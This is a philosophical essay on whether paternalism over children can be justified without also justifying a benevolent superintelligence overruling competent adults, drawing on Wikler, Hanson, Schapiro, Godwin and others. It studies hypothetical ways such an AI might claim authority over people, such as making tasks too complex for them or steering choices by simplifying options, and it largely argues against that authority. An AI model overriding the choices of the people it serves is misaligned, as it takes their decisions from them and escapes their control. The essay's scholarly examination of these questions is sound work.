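This threshold view explains why an adult may override a toddler but a genius may not override an adult. It also gives the 42-year-old a reply to Conly, who would treat adults more like children because they reason badly. Adults may fall well short of ideal reasoning and still reason well enough. The physician found that the 42-year-old understood her choice. The superintelligence could consider thousands more factors, but on Wikler's view its greater ability gives it no authority over her decision.

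Comparison with a more able guardian can still affect who counts as incompetent, though. *Epistocratic Paternalism*, an article about political rule by the wise, accepts that knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge, but holds that taking charge is plausibly justified if one person's competence is low enough and the other would do enough better. If those are two separate requirements, even a perfect guardian has no authority over someone whose competence is not low. But if a larger improvement can make up for a milder incompetence, the threshold for "low enough" rises with the guardian's ability, and a sufficiently able guardian could override almost anyone.

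Something similar can happen in medicine, where many ethicists think a patient should have to meet a stricter standard of competence when she stands to lose more by choosing badly. With an ordinary surgeon, the 42-year-old lowers her chance of survival by 49 percentage points if she keeps her foot. Suppose the superintelligence could guarantee her survival and fit a prosthesis that worked as well as the foot. Keeping the foot would then lower her chance by 50 points and gain her much less, so she would have to meet a stricter standard, although her decision would be no harder to understand. To prevent this, a defender of the threshold has to base it on the difficulty of the task and ignore how much better somebody else would choose.

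### A threshold that rises

Even a threshold that depends only on a task's difficulty may move, because people can make the task harder. Wikler discussed this worry in *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), a chapter about a future in which some people have artificially raised their intelligence. Robin Hanson quotes the chapter's main passages in *Future Incompetence* (2009), a blog post about the book in which both men had chapters.

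Wikler observes that people with mild or even moderate intellectual disabilities may not seem dull to themselves on certain farms but do as soon as they move to the city. Their abilities are the same in both places, but the majority has arranged the city to suit itself, and some people who managed on the farm are in danger there. Others then restrict their rights to protect them. A humane government leaves them as much choice as it safely can, but nobody thinks they have a natural right to a society simple enough for them to manage. Wikler asks whether people whose intelligence had been raised could treat the rest of us the same way, presumably with humanitarian intentions, and answers, "In a word: yes."

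Suppose we could score adults' ability to manage their own affairs, and the scores followed a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. In this example, the 42-year-old scores 110, higher than about three adults in four, and the superintelligence scores 1,000. Everyone's score stays the same, and only the score a person needs to manage ordinary life changes.

| Score that ordinary life requires | Adults below it, out of 1,000 | Is the 42-year-old competent? |
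|---|---|---|
| 70 | 23 | Yes |
| 85 | 159 | Yes |
| 100 | 500 | Yes |
| 115 | 841 | No |
| 130 | 977 | No |

If competence were comparative, the superintelligence could overrule her in every row, because it leads her by 890 points in each. On the threshold view, that lead doesn't matter in the first three rows. She becomes incompetent somewhere between the third and the fourth, though neither her ability nor the superintelligence's has changed.

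Her foot infection shows how this could happen. At present she has two options and a few facts to grasp, and we can suppose that this takes a score of 80. A hospital designed by and for far more capable minds might offer 400 treatments, each of which alters how well the others will work for the next thirty years. If choosing sensibly among them takes a score of 130, she is no longer competent to choose her own treatment, even though neither she nor her infection has changed.

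In a society run by ordinary adults, the threshold can rise only so far, because the people who design the leases, tax forms and hospitals also have to use them, and a majority that made life too hard for itself would soon notice. That check disappears if more capable minds do the designing. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want*, an article on threats from neurotechnology, suggests that advanced societies already seem to need increasing cognitive capacities. Schrag mentioned that adults cannot buy powerful drugs without a doctor's authorisation, and thought such restrictions might become more common as technical knowledge grew.

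Politics could change in the same way as medicine. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, points out that adults think they are entitled to run democratic institutions that legally exclude children and that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand. Vastly enhanced beings might seem equally entitled to replace those institutions with more sophisticated ones in which ordinary humans could not participate effectively. He adds that if it became permissible to exclude ordinary humans in this way, that change may itself harm them.

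### Hanson's challenge and the replies

Hanson turned Wikler's argument into a test for paternalists. He asked whether those who think their superior minds justify ruling other people's lives would accept being ruled by future people with greatly enhanced minds.

One of Hanson's readers answered "No." Another said he would welcome a benevolent AI overlord, because he would be happier, more intelligent and still alive, and his life would be more fulfilling by his own standards. A third replied that even if paternalists are hypocrites, their arguments may be sound. That seems right, and Hanson's question is aimed at people who think competence is comparative. Someone who holds the threshold view can consistently restrain a toddler and refuse to be ruled by a genius, at least as long as the threshold stays the same.

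One commenter doubted that ever-greater intelligence would keep producing new grounds for paternalism. He supposed that rationality has an upper bound and that further enhancement would mostly add processing speed, so after enough generations each would be little more rational than the last. But ordinary adults may be far below that bound. Speed can also affect competence, because a person who would need a century to compare the 400 treatments can't compare them before the infection kills her. The commenter also asked whether paternalists would know what was in other people's interests, even with a cognitive advantage. This is a serious objection to most guardians, but the test case rules it out by stipulation.

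Other readers questioned how society treats people with disabilities now. One thought that destroying farms and replacing them with asylums was itself incompetent paternalism. Another replied that adults with disabilities vote, marry and have careers when they get the support they need, and do not want society to regress for their sake. This treatment matters to Wikler's argument because he reasons that if we may restrict the rights of less capable people, more capable people may restrict ours. He wonders whether we resent that prospect only because we would be the ones restricted. Anyone who rejects his conclusion can instead conclude that we have been too quick to restrict the rights of people who cannot cope with the society we built.

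### Where the threshold should be

Adults chose the present threshold for competence, and it is just low enough for nearly all of them to pass, which looks suspicious. Godwin insists that anyone who sets it at the average ability of people reaching the age of majority must justify that choice.

Adults arguably pass the threshold for competence because they designed most of the tasks for people like themselves, so the threshold matches their abilities without overstating them. This seems a good answer to the charge that adults rigged the standard, but it leaves them exposed to Wikler's worry. Someone else, such as a superintelligence, might design future tasks that adults can't manage.

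*Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) replies to Wikler that classical liberalism allows the competent to restrict the liberties of the incompetent for their own good, but does not allow the enhanced to do the same to people of normal ability. This defence works as long as people of normal ability still count as competent. Their competence is in doubt in the lower rows of the table, so a liberal needs a standard of competence that doesn't rise as life gets harder.

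One way to find such a standard is to ask which abilities matter to paternalism in general, without trying to justify the line between adults and children. Godwin's most obvious candidates are consciousness and language. An unconscious patient can't make a decision, and a person without language can do little to show others what she understands. A more complicated world wouldn't take either ability away from the 42-year-old, so a threshold based on them would permanently protect her from paternalism. But it would also protect the 12-year-old and nearly every child in primary school. John Rawls thought that anyone with a certain minimum sense of justice is entitled to the same liberty as everyone else, but Godwin objects that Rawls says too little about who meets the minimum.

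The proficiency argument struggles to justify paternalism over children without also justifying a superintelligence's paternalism over adults. A low, fixed threshold of competence rules out paternalism over adults, but also over most children. If the threshold is instead the ability to manage the whole of modern life, children fall below it, but adults stay above it only while modern life is simple enough for them to manage.

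A compromise would be to require a reasonable grasp of the ordinary events of a human life, such as work, love, illness and death, and of how one's choices might turn out. Most adults in any society could meet that standard, unlike young children, but so could many adolescents, so the age of majority would probably have to fall. Schrag thought a good case could be made for 14 or 15. This standard seems the most defensible threshold, though an adult who meets it might still not understand every choice she faces in a more complicated society.

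Schrag also considered a threshold of experience above which a person's freedom would have absolute value. He saw that only the risk of disastrous choices could explain why freedom should count for less below the threshold, and that nothing guarantees that most people will always be above it. He still recommended keeping a firm boundary between children and adults, as a kind of "noble lie" that everyone believes for their own good. Relying on most adults to manage their lives better than most children seemed far safer than relying on a ruler to be benevolent. That comparison no longer favours the boundary if the guardian's benevolence and judgement are certain.

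### Making life easier to manage

A superintelligence might also lower the threshold for competence. One of Hanson's readers claimed that the world was becoming harder to navigate. Another replied that he might go a lot hungrier if dropped without warning into the eighteenth century than a person from that century would if brought forward to ours. A third complained that warning labels and slow-moving classrooms already adapt society to its least able members. Extremely complicated systems can still be easy to use, as air travel is for passengers who don't understand aerodynamics.

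In the hospital with 400 treatments, the superintelligence could explain the choice as a good doctor would. It might tell the woman that one group of treatments gives her the best chance of living, another lets her keep her foot, and a third will leave her in less pain, and then answer her questions. If that brings the required score back down to 80, she is competent again, and nobody has had to close the hospital or give up its cures. This matters because holding technology back would mean losing some of its benefits. Douglas notes that enhancement could speed up science and help with pandemics and climate change, which would benefit unenhanced people too.

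If a superintelligence can easily explain the decision to a patient, it can hardly cite her incompetence as a reason to overrule her. That would be like a landlord replacing the stairs with a ladder and then declaring an elderly tenant unfit to live upstairs. A defender of Wikler might answer that we do something similar whenever we build a city that some people can't manage, but redesigning a city is expensive, and explaining one decision to one patient would take a superintelligence almost no effort.

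Simplifying choices has its own danger, because whoever reduces 400 treatments to three has a great deal of control over which one the patient gets. If she can ask what was left out and insist on a treatment that wasn't on the list, the superintelligence is advising her. Otherwise, it may be steering her as firmly as a parent who lets a child choose between two acceptable pairs of pyjamas.

### What would put her below the line

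In the test case as it stands, the 42-year-old is incompetent only if competence is measured relative to others. That standard would justify too much paternalism even without a superintelligence. Schrag asks whether his psychoanalyst might understand his situation and its possibilities better than he does, but few people would let the analyst take charge of his life for that reason.

An adult would fall below a threshold of competence only if the decisions she faces became too difficult for her, and no explanation, advice or redesign that the superintelligence could reasonably provide would make them manageable again. This could happen, because some choices may depend on so many interacting consequences that any summary short enough for a human to follow would leave out what matters most. But this would be true only of those particular choices, and the superintelligence's general superiority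 does not establish that it is true of any.

She might keep control over everything else, since a guardian's power can be limited to the things she can't do. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* argues that such limits can give people more freedom without removing the protection they need. Even an incompetent person's wishes may still count. In *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, Bromwich and Millum (2026) argue that others should respect the decisions of people with marginal autonomy while still protecting them from harm. So if the 42-year-old couldn't follow the choice among 400 treatments, the superintelligence might be entitled to choose one for her, but she could still decide whom to marry, what to believe and when to go to bed.

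## The lack of a settled will

In her attributability argument, Schapiro claims that adults may override children because a child's choices, whether good or bad, are not yet fully her own. She thinks the argument from incompetence misses what matters because it concerns how well a person chooses. An adult acts from a unified standpoint that counts as her will, so anyone who forces her to act differently takes over an authority that belongs to her. A child doesn't have such a standpoint yet, so forcing her to do something may upset her, but it doesn't take that authority from her.

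This gives the physician a way to distinguish the two patients with infected feet. Their refusals are alike, but the authority of the same words can depend on who says them. If a chief executive and a trainee each tell a supplier "We accept your offer", only the chief executive has committed the company, however sensible the offer was. Schapiro thinks adults can commit themselves in a similar way by what they say, and that children can't yet.

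### Choices that do not speak for the chooser

Schapiro wants a justification that would satisfy even a strict anti-paternalist such as Howard Cohen. She begins with Kant's Formula of Humanity, which requires us always to treat humanity in a person as an end and never only as a means. By "humanity" Kant means the power of choice. One could read the principle as permitting interference whenever it serves the person's interests, or only when it develops her power of choice. Both readings are too weak for Cohen, because even the stricter one would let some adults take charge of improving others. The reading that suits him lets us offer a person a benefit but rules out force, coercion and deception, whatever good they might do, because each takes away her chance to accept or refuse.

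Infants pose no problem for a strict anti-paternalist, but a two-year-old who shouts that she won't go to bed does. She clearly has a will of some sort, so an anti-paternalist who puts her to bed anyway needs a reason to think it isn't working properly.

Schapiro compares a child to a woman prone to severe depression who, during an episode, decides to quit a job she normally enjoys. Her friend has failed to persuade her not to, and considers pretending to drive her to work but taking her somewhere that usually makes her feel better, so that she doesn't quit. Schapiro thinks that even a strict anti-paternalist can allow some exceptions of this kind, but only because depression has taken over the woman's deliberation and her decision is no longer her own, not because quitting is unwise. The woman is no longer herself, and a child is similarly not yet herself, although childhood is a normal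 stage of life and depression is an illness.

Schapiro uses a comparison with property to explain two ways an action can be someone's own. I can hold a book that belongs to you, and I can own a book that is in your house. Similarly, a person produces an action when her beliefs and desires cause it, and she authors it when she claims it as representing her and answers for it. A corporate official who takes responsibility for an employee's bad decision authors an action she didn't produce. Children, in Schapiro's view, produce actions that they are not in a position to author.

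### Impulse and reflection

Schapiro takes her explanation of why children can't author their actions from Kant. Animals act on instinct. A deer that runs from a noise acts, but it follows a law that nature gave it and that it cannot question. Human beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a good reason to act. Once they can do that, an impulse alone can't settle what they do, and they need principles of their own to decide which impulses to follow. Kant adds that nobody can work out these principles all at once, so others have to do it for the child at first. Schapiro interprets Kant as saying that a full person has finished working out her principles and acts on her own authority.

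Schapiro compares infants to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called wantons, creatures that have desires but no view about which ones to act on. Toddlers begin to demand reasons from themselves and other people, and adults then start to see them as having minds of their own. But she thinks instinct still strongly influences what children notice and want, so adults should consult children but not be bound by what they say.

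The same idea explains why adults blame children less. Schapiro describes a six-year-old who draws on her father's desk with a marker pen. Even if she knew better and could have stopped herself, her father will typically feel disappointed in her rather than resentful, as he would if his wife had done it. He disciplines her to show her that this isn't the person she should become. This counts in favour of the attributability argument, because the argument covers responsibility as well as freedom. Adults who are merely bad at making decisions usually aren't blamed less for it.

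An obvious objection is that parents deciding whether a teenager may drive ask how likely he is to crash, not whether the crash would be his own act. Schapiro replies that proficiency matters to how adults use their authority, but only attributability explains why they have any. Men once controlled which rights women had, but they were never entitled to, however well or badly women would have used those rights.

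This reply revises Schapiro's 1999 suggestion that growing children acquire authority over their choices one area at a time, so a 12-year-old might author her choice of friends before she could author a medical decision. By 2003 she thought that attributability settles the background question of who has authority, after which proficiency can decide particular freedoms. The later view better fits the physician's blanket reply to the 12-year-old. It also makes judging the girl's general status correctly more important, because she cannot gain the last word just by showing that she understands amputation.

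### The state of nature and play

Schapiro (1999), in *What is a child?*, asks what could justify treating a person as if her life were "not quite her own to lead". She answers partly by comparison with Kant's political philosophy. In a state of nature, people have no common political authority. If they disagree about who owns a field, nobody is entitled to settle the dispute, so there is no firm basis for calling anyone the rightful owner. To leave this condition, they have to unite under a single authority.

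PLATO's *What is a child*, a short essay from an organisation that promotes philosophy for young people, explains the comparison. A child needs principles to choose among her desires, but she has no developed will on which to base them. Suppose she wants her friend's toy, wants her friend to like her, and also wants to go home. She has no basis for ranking these wishes, so she may act on whichever is strongest. She becomes an adult when she has "pulled herself together" and can speak for herself as a whole. Schapiro calls the resulting structure a character. It includes a plan of life and governs how she pursues her own desires while dealing with other people on terms they can accept, though it doesn't have to answer every practical question.

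Building such a standpoint seems to require already having one. Schapiro answers that children build it partly through play. A girl who pretends to be a doctor gives orders and makes diagnoses in a small world that she runs. She is trying out a self and learning how it feels to speak in her own voice before she really has one. Adolescents do something similar when they identify intensely but provisionally with a group of friends or a celebrity, which Franklin-Hall describes as a more earnest kind of play.

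### What adults owe in return

Even if children can't govern themselves, it doesn't follow that adults should govern them. They could be left to their instincts, and Schapiro admits that adult rule is just as alien to the child as instinct is, and in itself no better. Adults have to make it better, at a minimum by protecting the child's interests more effectively than her instincts would.

Parents must also help a child out of the condition that justifies their authority. Schapiro thinks a child has an interest in becoming able to govern herself, because she is already on the way to doing so. A parent who keeps his daughter safe and happy but never lets her decide anything therefore oversteps his authority.

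Schapiro adds that when adults restrict a child in daily life, they should, as far as possible, present the restriction as an application of a principle that the child could one day adopt as her own. "Ask before you take other people's things" meets this standard even if a three-year-old can't follow the reasons for it, but "Because I say so" does not. Children learn to live by principles partly by living with people who do, and Schapiro concludes that adults may govern children only if they act like adults.

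She applies the same reasoning to honesty. Parents may sometimes keep frightening facts from a child because fear would determine how the child took them in, leaving no room to form a view. Misjudging the facts' importance would not by itself justify withholding them, since a doctor owes adult patients the truth however little they know about medicine.

Some philosophers dislike the idea that childhood is something to get out of. *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children* (Gheaus 2015) places Schapiro in a tradition going back to Aristotle that sees children as imperfect because they are not yet finished adults. The PLATO essay, written by someone who does philosophy with children, describes them as unusually open to what is mysterious about human life and treats this openness as valuable in itself. If so, adults owe children more than help in growing up. But a child could have much that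 adults have lost and still lack authority over her own life, so this objection does not refute the central claim.

### Too high for adults or too low for children

Godwin attacks the central claim by arguing that any standard for morally meaningful choice will be too vague to apply, too high for most adults to meet, or low enough for all but the youngest children to meet.

Her evidence that the Kantian standard is too high comes from a 20-year study of how moral judgment develops, by Anne Colby, Lawrence Kohlberg and their colleagues. Kohlberg had proposed six stages. At the lowest two, people reason about morality in terms of pleasure and self-interest, and at the middle two, in terms of pleasing others and obeying social rules. At stage five they appeal to rights and a social contract, and at stage six to universal ethical principles, much as Kant would want. Godwin reports that the researchers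 dropped stage six because no subject had reached it. By the age of 36, only 62% had reached stage four, the "law and order" stage, and fewer than 10% ever reached stage five. Yet even the youngest children in the studies could give some rationale for their moral judgments.

Schapiro says that her argument doesn't depend on Kant's view that only the moral law can complete the task of forming a will of one's own. If it did, these figures would badly undermine it. Someone who believes firmly in law and order may never have thought about universal principles and still have a stable outlook from which she judges her desires. Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons for moral judgments, so they are a poor guide to whether the 42-year-old's wish to keep her foot is really hers.

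Godwin's figures on religious conversion are more direct evidence of whether people's values are settled. In 2009 the Pew Forum on Religion and Public Life found that roughly half of Americans had changed their religion, many of them more than once. More of them had changed as adults than as minors, although conversion becomes much rarer with age. Many adults therefore seem to lack the settled values that supposedly entitle them to run their own lives, at least in religion, which usually matters a great deal.

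People can change religion for very different reasons, though. A woman who leaves her church after ten years of doubt is using her standpoint, while someone who joins whichever church his latest friends attend may not have one. Godwin cites a similar point about politics, that adults often change their views because they have learned something, which is arguably a reason to respect the new views more. So although the Pew figures don't show that half of American adults lack a will, they make it hard to treat the mere fact that children change their minds as evidence that children lack one.

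Godwin points out that adults constantly rely on quick, unreflective judgments and often make major decisions because something feels right. If adulthood required complete freedom from instinct, no one would be an adult, but if the standard is lowered to what Schapiro calls an "ordering of impulses", most children in primary school would meet it. Grill thinks the behavioural findings that Conly relies on make it doubtful that even adults have the unified perspective Schapiro describes, and suggests that people who think they have it may be deceiving themselves.

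### A status and not an age group

Schapiro replies that "child" and "adult" name a status, as "owner" and "trespasser" do in law, and she doesn't define them by age or biology. She accepts that nobody fully achieves autonomy in Kant's sense, but says we apply these ideal concepts to ourselves and each other anyway because we could not hold people to moral requirements without them. According to Godwin, she rejects the idea that children differ from adults only in their degree of autonomy, because it would not explain why adults must raise children whether the children like it or not.

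Treating "child" and "adult" as statuses protects the theory from counterexamples. A reflective 15-year-old with firm principles doesn't refute it, because she may count as an adult. But it also leaves open which actual people adults may overrule. Godwin suspects that Schapiro tailored her idea of a child to justify the paternalism we already practise, and reports that Schapiro confirmed this in correspondence. The argument then seems to show only that if our treatment of children is justified, they must lack wills of their own in the relevant sense. Someone who doubts that we are entitled to overrule a 12-year-old can accept this and conclude that we are not.

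The physician has checked that the 12-year-old understands the odds. Under Schapiro's theory, he would therefore also have to find out whether her refusal fits with other things she cares about, whether she holds to it when she is calm, and whether she can say why it matters more to her than the risk. She might well meet these conditions. If he overrides her without asking, he is basing his decision on her age, not on whether her will is settled.

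### What young children already have

Some philosophers think children have a will of their own much earlier than Schapiro allows. Grill reports Amy Mullin's argument that children under ten have at least some autonomy in some areas of their lives because they meet four conditions: their desires are stable enough over time, they have enough self-control to act on their commitments and goals, they understand how their actions will help or hinder those goals, and they are confident they can reach them.

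A nine-year-old who is learning the violin can easily meet all four. She still wants to play well next month, practises when she would rather watch television, knows that skipping practice will spoil the concert, and believes that she can learn the piece. When her parents stop the lessons for her own good, they seem to override more than an impulse. Schapiro could answer that the girl has commitments but no character to unite them. But many adults are in much the same position. They are steady parents and conscientious workers who have never asked how their commitments fit together.

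Other evidence in Grill supports the same conclusion. Sam Frankel interviewed children aged 9 to 11 and argued that they navigate a moral world much like that of adults, well aware of power and of how people enforce rules. David Archard cites research by Olive Stevens suggesting that children of seven can use information intelligently and independently, and that by eleven they typically know enough about politics to make informed judgments. This evidence suggests that children begin to have a standpoint well before adolescence, at least in areas they know, though it doesn't show that they have a plan of life.

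Franklin-Hall raises a different problem with the claim that unruly desires are alien to the child. The depressed woman has a self that enjoyed her job, and her urge to quit is foreign to that self. A child who hasn't yet formed an identity has nothing for her desires to be foreign to. If they are alien instead to the adult she will become, her parents are acting for somebody who doesn't exist yet. It may be better to say that a small child's desires belong to her but don't amount to a decision. That would be enough to show that overriding them doesn't usurp her authority, though it makes childhood less like depression than Schapiro supposes.

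Franklin-Hall prefers to explain the difference by dignity. A child who can't yet reflect on her desires may find restraint frustrating, but she has no conception of herself to express in her actions, so restraint can't demean her as it would an adult. This fits babies and perhaps two-year-olds. But Schroeder (2020) observes in *Treating like a child* that being treated like a child often offends even a child's dignity, and that his own four-year-old dislikes it, especially from a sister. Godwin likewise complains that adults overlook how humiliating children find being forced to do things. If humiliation requires a sense of self, children seem to acquire one long before adults stop overruling them.

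### Settling as part of a good life

In *Autonomy and Settling* (*Utilitas*, 2015), Rosa Terlazzo treats being settled as part of a person's well-being. On this view, the reason not to uproot a person's settled commitments is that doing so makes her worse off. For Schapiro, by contrast, these commitments matter because they give a person authority over her life, whether or not it goes well.

According to the summary of Terlazzo's talk *Respect for Autonomy or Promotion of Autonomy*, commitments can form "behind our backs" if we don't examine them, and an adult may be worse off than she would have been with better ones. But she can't now become the person she would have been, so others must respect her autonomy. Young children have not yet formed commitments, so the state should promote their autonomy to help them learn to choose their commitments wisely from the start.

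This explains the ordinary difference in treatment without claiming that children have no will. A 42-year-old who has organised her life around mountain walking would lose a great deal if made to give it up, while a six-year-old could still come to love many other things. But a reason based on well-being can be outweighed, and a superintelligence might find that a particular loss is worth bearing. If it could also replace her love of walking with something better and leave her just as settled, we could no longer object that she can't become a different person. Schapiro would still object because the woman has not agreed to the change, even if she would be content afterwards.

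### What could take away an adult's will

The 42-year-old's refusal comes from her own standpoint, and it is still hers even though the superintelligence could make a better decision. It would also still be hers in a more complicated hospital, where she might count as incompetent because the decision requires more ability. On the attributability argument, then, the superintelligence may advise her but not overrule her, however large the benefit. To overrule her, it would have to show that she has no settled will.

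According to psychological research that Franklin-Hall cites, many adults have no firm commitments, are still working out who they are, or have never examined the values they grew up with. The PLATO essay asks whether we would have to treat such people like children. If a settled will requires a finished plan of life, it seems we would, and parents or the state could claim authority over them even without a superintelligence.

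Liberals can avoid this as they do with competence, by setting a standard low enough for nearly every adult to meet. Suppose our patient has just left her marriage and her church, and isn't sure what she wants from the rest of her life. She can still think about it, talk to friends, try something and change course. That is enough to meet a minimal standard, but most teenagers would meet it too.

The superintelligence would be very good at finding flaws in the woman's will. It could show her that her preferences change with the wording of a question, that she borrowed her ambitions from her sister, and that her principles conflict in ways she has never noticed. It could probably do the same to anyone. If adults are immune from paternalism only because their wills are unified, their immunity may have depended on nobody being able to look closely enough. This seems a strong reason to prefer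 the minimal standard, which requires her to be able to judge and revise her desires but not to have made them all consistent.

Some choices also change the person who makes them. Godwin mentions the philosopher L. A. Paul's example of having a child. Nobody can know what being a parent is like before becoming one, and parenthood often changes people's values in ways they couldn't have predicted. Losing a foot might be like this too. A person making such a choice has a settled will, but her will may be different afterwards.

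A superintelligence could tell her things she can't find out for herself, such as how much she would love the child and what she would stop caring about. But suppose it predicts that she would be glad of either life. Then her later approval doesn't favour either choice, and she can only decide from her present standpoint. If it predicts instead that one life would go better, the concern is that she might choose badly, which is the proficiency argument again. Her ignorance of what parenthood is like gives her a good reason to listen to the prediction, but it doesn't make the decision somebody else's, since couples deciding to have a first child are all ignorant in this way and don't need a guardian.

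The most serious threat to her will is a world that changes too fast. She might have built her life around her work as a nurse, the care of her ageing parents and the expectation that she will die in her eighties. If, within five years, machines do all the nursing, her parents are young again and nobody has to die, her values will no longer help her decide how to spend the day, let alone the next two centuries.

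One upheaval of this kind would probably not destroy her will. Emigrants and widows also find that their old plans make no sense, and we don't think they have become children. They still have the character from which to make new plans, and Schapiro's adult doesn't need to have worked out every question in advance. But making new plans takes time. If everything changed again every few months, the woman might never form a view of one world before she had to live in the next, and might just follow whatever impulse was strongest. It is hard to say how fast the changes would have to come, but at some speed the attributability argument's premise could become true of an adult with nothing wrong with her.

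If the superintelligence had caused these changes, it would be basing its claim to authority on a condition it had created. Even if it hadn't, Schapiro's limits on adults' authority over children would apply to it. It would have to act on principles the woman could come to accept as her own, rather than decide each case by what did her the most good. It would also have to help her regain a settled will, perhaps by slowing the changes down or keeping part of her life as it was. As she became able to make decisions, it would have to return them to her, which the guardian in the test case never has to do.

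## The protection of children's interests

Many children seem to have a will of their own, so it is hard to defend paternalism by denying that they do. Defenders of interest protection don't have to deny it, because they put a child's welfare and future ahead of her choices. On their view, the physician may put the 12-year-old's survival first even if her refusal is entirely her own.

### Rights that protect choices and rights that protect interests

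Philosophers disagree about what it is to have a right. According to the choice theory, a right gives its holder control over somebody else's duty. A surgeon has a duty not to cut into a patient, and the patient can insist on that duty or release the surgeon from it by consenting. According to the interest theory, a person has a right when one of her interests is important enough to put others under a duty, whether or not she can control that duty. A baby can't release anyone from a duty, but its interest in being fed is important enough that somebody has a duty to feed it.

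The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* explains how children became a test case for the two theories. According to the choice theory, only those who can exercise choice have rights, so if children can't, they have no rights. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick thought it evident that children do have rights, and concluded that the choice theory is false. A choice theorist can instead accept that children have no rights and still say that adults must look after them, because people can have duties that don't correspond to anybody's right.

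Peter Vallentyne (2003), in *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing*, sees no reason to apply one theory of rights to everybody. He thinks autonomous agents have mainly choice-protecting rights, while other beings who can feel have interest-protecting ones. On his view, surgery that benefits a 4-year-old as much as possible does not violate her right to bodily security even if she objects, though it would normally violate an objecting adult's. Pointless or needlessly dangerous surgery violates the child's right even if she agrees. In this respect the child has more protection than an adult, because she can't waive it.

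Harry Brighouse, in *How Should Children Be Heard?*, reaches a similar position using the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between welfare rights and agency rights. Welfare rights are rights to what everyone needs for their well-being, such as food, shelter and basic health care. Agency rights are rights to act on one's own judgement, for example by voting, marrying or joining a religion. Adults have both, and can use their agency rights to give up some welfare, as the 42-year-old does when she refuses the amputation. Brighouse thinks children generally have only welfare rights. He thinks adults should still listen to children, because it helps them find out what is good for the child. He adds that an adult can't decide for a child as freely as she decides about her own life. Her authority is more like that of a judge, who may run the courtroom only to give people due process.

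In *Children's Choices or Children's Interests*, Samantha Brennan (2002) proposes that a child's rights first protect her interests and then, as she becomes autonomous, gradually come to protect her choices, including those that don't serve her welfare. This seems more plausible than a sudden change on one birthday, but the physician can't use it to determine how autonomous a 12-year-old is. Vallentyne also believes the change is gradual, and leaves open how and when it happens. The protection of interests therefore explains how to treat someone who isn't autonomous, but we need another account to determine who isn't.

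### The interests at stake

A guardian who wants to protect a child's interests has at least four to consider:

- **Present welfare:** her health, safety and enjoyment now. Grill notes that mainstream political philosophers have only recently recognised a good childhood as valuable in itself, and not just as preparation for adulthood.
- **Later welfare:** how well her life will go once she has grown up.
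- **Later autonomy:** her ability as an adult to choose among worthwhile ways of living.
- **Present liberty:** being able to do what she wants now, without anyone forcing her to do otherwise.

A child's interests often conflict. School, for example, takes away much of her present liberty, and sometimes her enjoyment, for the sake of her later welfare and autonomy.

Joel Feinberg's idea of a child's right to an open future is meant to protect the interests she will have later in life. It covers rights that others hold in trust for her until she is an adult and can exercise them herself. A baby can't walk yet, but anyone who cut off her legs would already have violated the right to walk that she will have later.

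It is less clear how open the future has to be. Feinberg sometimes says that education should give a child as many opportunities as possible. Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro object that we may have no way to count someone's options, and that some good lives require closing off others. A child who trains intensively as a musician, for example, may lose careers she could otherwise have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a different standard, enough autonomy to make reasonable choices about one's life, which seems better than maximising opportunities. Either standard favours amputation in the hospital case, since dying would close off every future, including those still possible after losing a foot.

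Adults can also make choices that limit their future liberty. Feinberg would let them, because respecting a person's autonomy includes respecting choices that reduce it. Grill asks why anyone should expect a person's future to be most open when she turns 18. She would probably be more mature and better informed at 30, especially if other people arranged her twenties with that in mind. If keeping her future open were enough to justify overriding her choices, her parents could reasonably ask to keep doing so until she was 30.

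### Weighing the benefit against the cost of force

Godwin sets out a minimum condition that any justified paternalism has to meet, which she calls the "paternalistic calculus". The benefits to the person must outweigh the harm to her interests, and a benefit she would have obtained anyway doesn't count. We can write this as a formula:

net benefit = (her outcome if forced − her outcome if left free) − the cost to her of being forced

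If the result is negative, the interference isn't even good for her. On a pure balancing view, the interference is permissible whenever the result is positive.

To apply the formula to the two patients with infected feet, suppose for illustration that a life with both feet is worth 100 and a life with a prosthetic foot is worth 90. Forced amputation gives the patient a 99% chance of living with a prosthesis, which is worth 0.99 × 90 = 89.1. Antibiotics alone give her a 50% chance of living with both feet, which is worth 0.50 × 100 = 50. The benefit of forcing her is therefore 39.1. If the harm from the fear and humiliation of being forced is 5, the net benefit is 34.1.

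The result is the same for both patients, so pure balancing permits the physician to amputate the foot in both cases. To reverse the result for the adult alone, we have to count the loss of choice as a further harm, weighted at more than 34.1 for her and less than 34.1 for the child. Losing the decision would then have to be more than three times as bad for her as losing the foot, and about as bad as a 34% risk of death.

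The patients themselves must be using different weights. If a patient is comparing expected outcomes and prefers a 50% chance of living with both feet to a 99% chance of living with one, she must value life with a prosthesis at less than 50.5. Amputation is good for her only if she is wrong about this. Godwin points out that paternalists probably have to assume that people have interests they don't appreciate, since otherwise a guardian could rarely claim to serve someone's interests over her objections.

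The required weight also changes with the patient's chance of surviving with antibiotics alone. The table varies only that chance.

| Chance of survival with antibiotics alone | Benefit of forced amputation | Net benefit, which her interest in choosing must exceed to protect her |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 39.1 | 34.1 |
| 20% | 69.1 | 64.1 |
| 0% | 89.1 | 84.1 |

On the usual view, a competent adult may refuse treatment even if she is certain to die without it, so her interest in choosing must be worth more than 84.1. The physician doesn't think a child's choice binds him, so he would presumably overrule the child in the first row too, where the gain is small, which makes the child's interest in the same choice worth less than 4.1. The adult's interest would then have to weigh more than twenty times as much as the child's, although they understand the decision equally well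 and give the same reason for it. A ratio that large suggests that most people aren't weighing the adult's choice at all.

### Whether a child's interests weigh the same

Grill gives two reasons why balancing will often produce different results for children and adults. One is that children are less prudent, so they usually gain more from interference. This is a good reason to interfere more with a toddler, but it doesn't apply to the two patients, who would make the same choice and face the same odds.

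Grill's other reason is that interference usually hurts children less than adults, partly because children have fewer settled commitments for it to disrupt. Children are also used to being controlled, and control carries less stigma for them. The point about what children are used to is awkward for anyone defending the practice, because they are used to control only because adults control them. Grill warns that many children are oppressed, and that this can seem more normal when people describe children as lacking a proper will.

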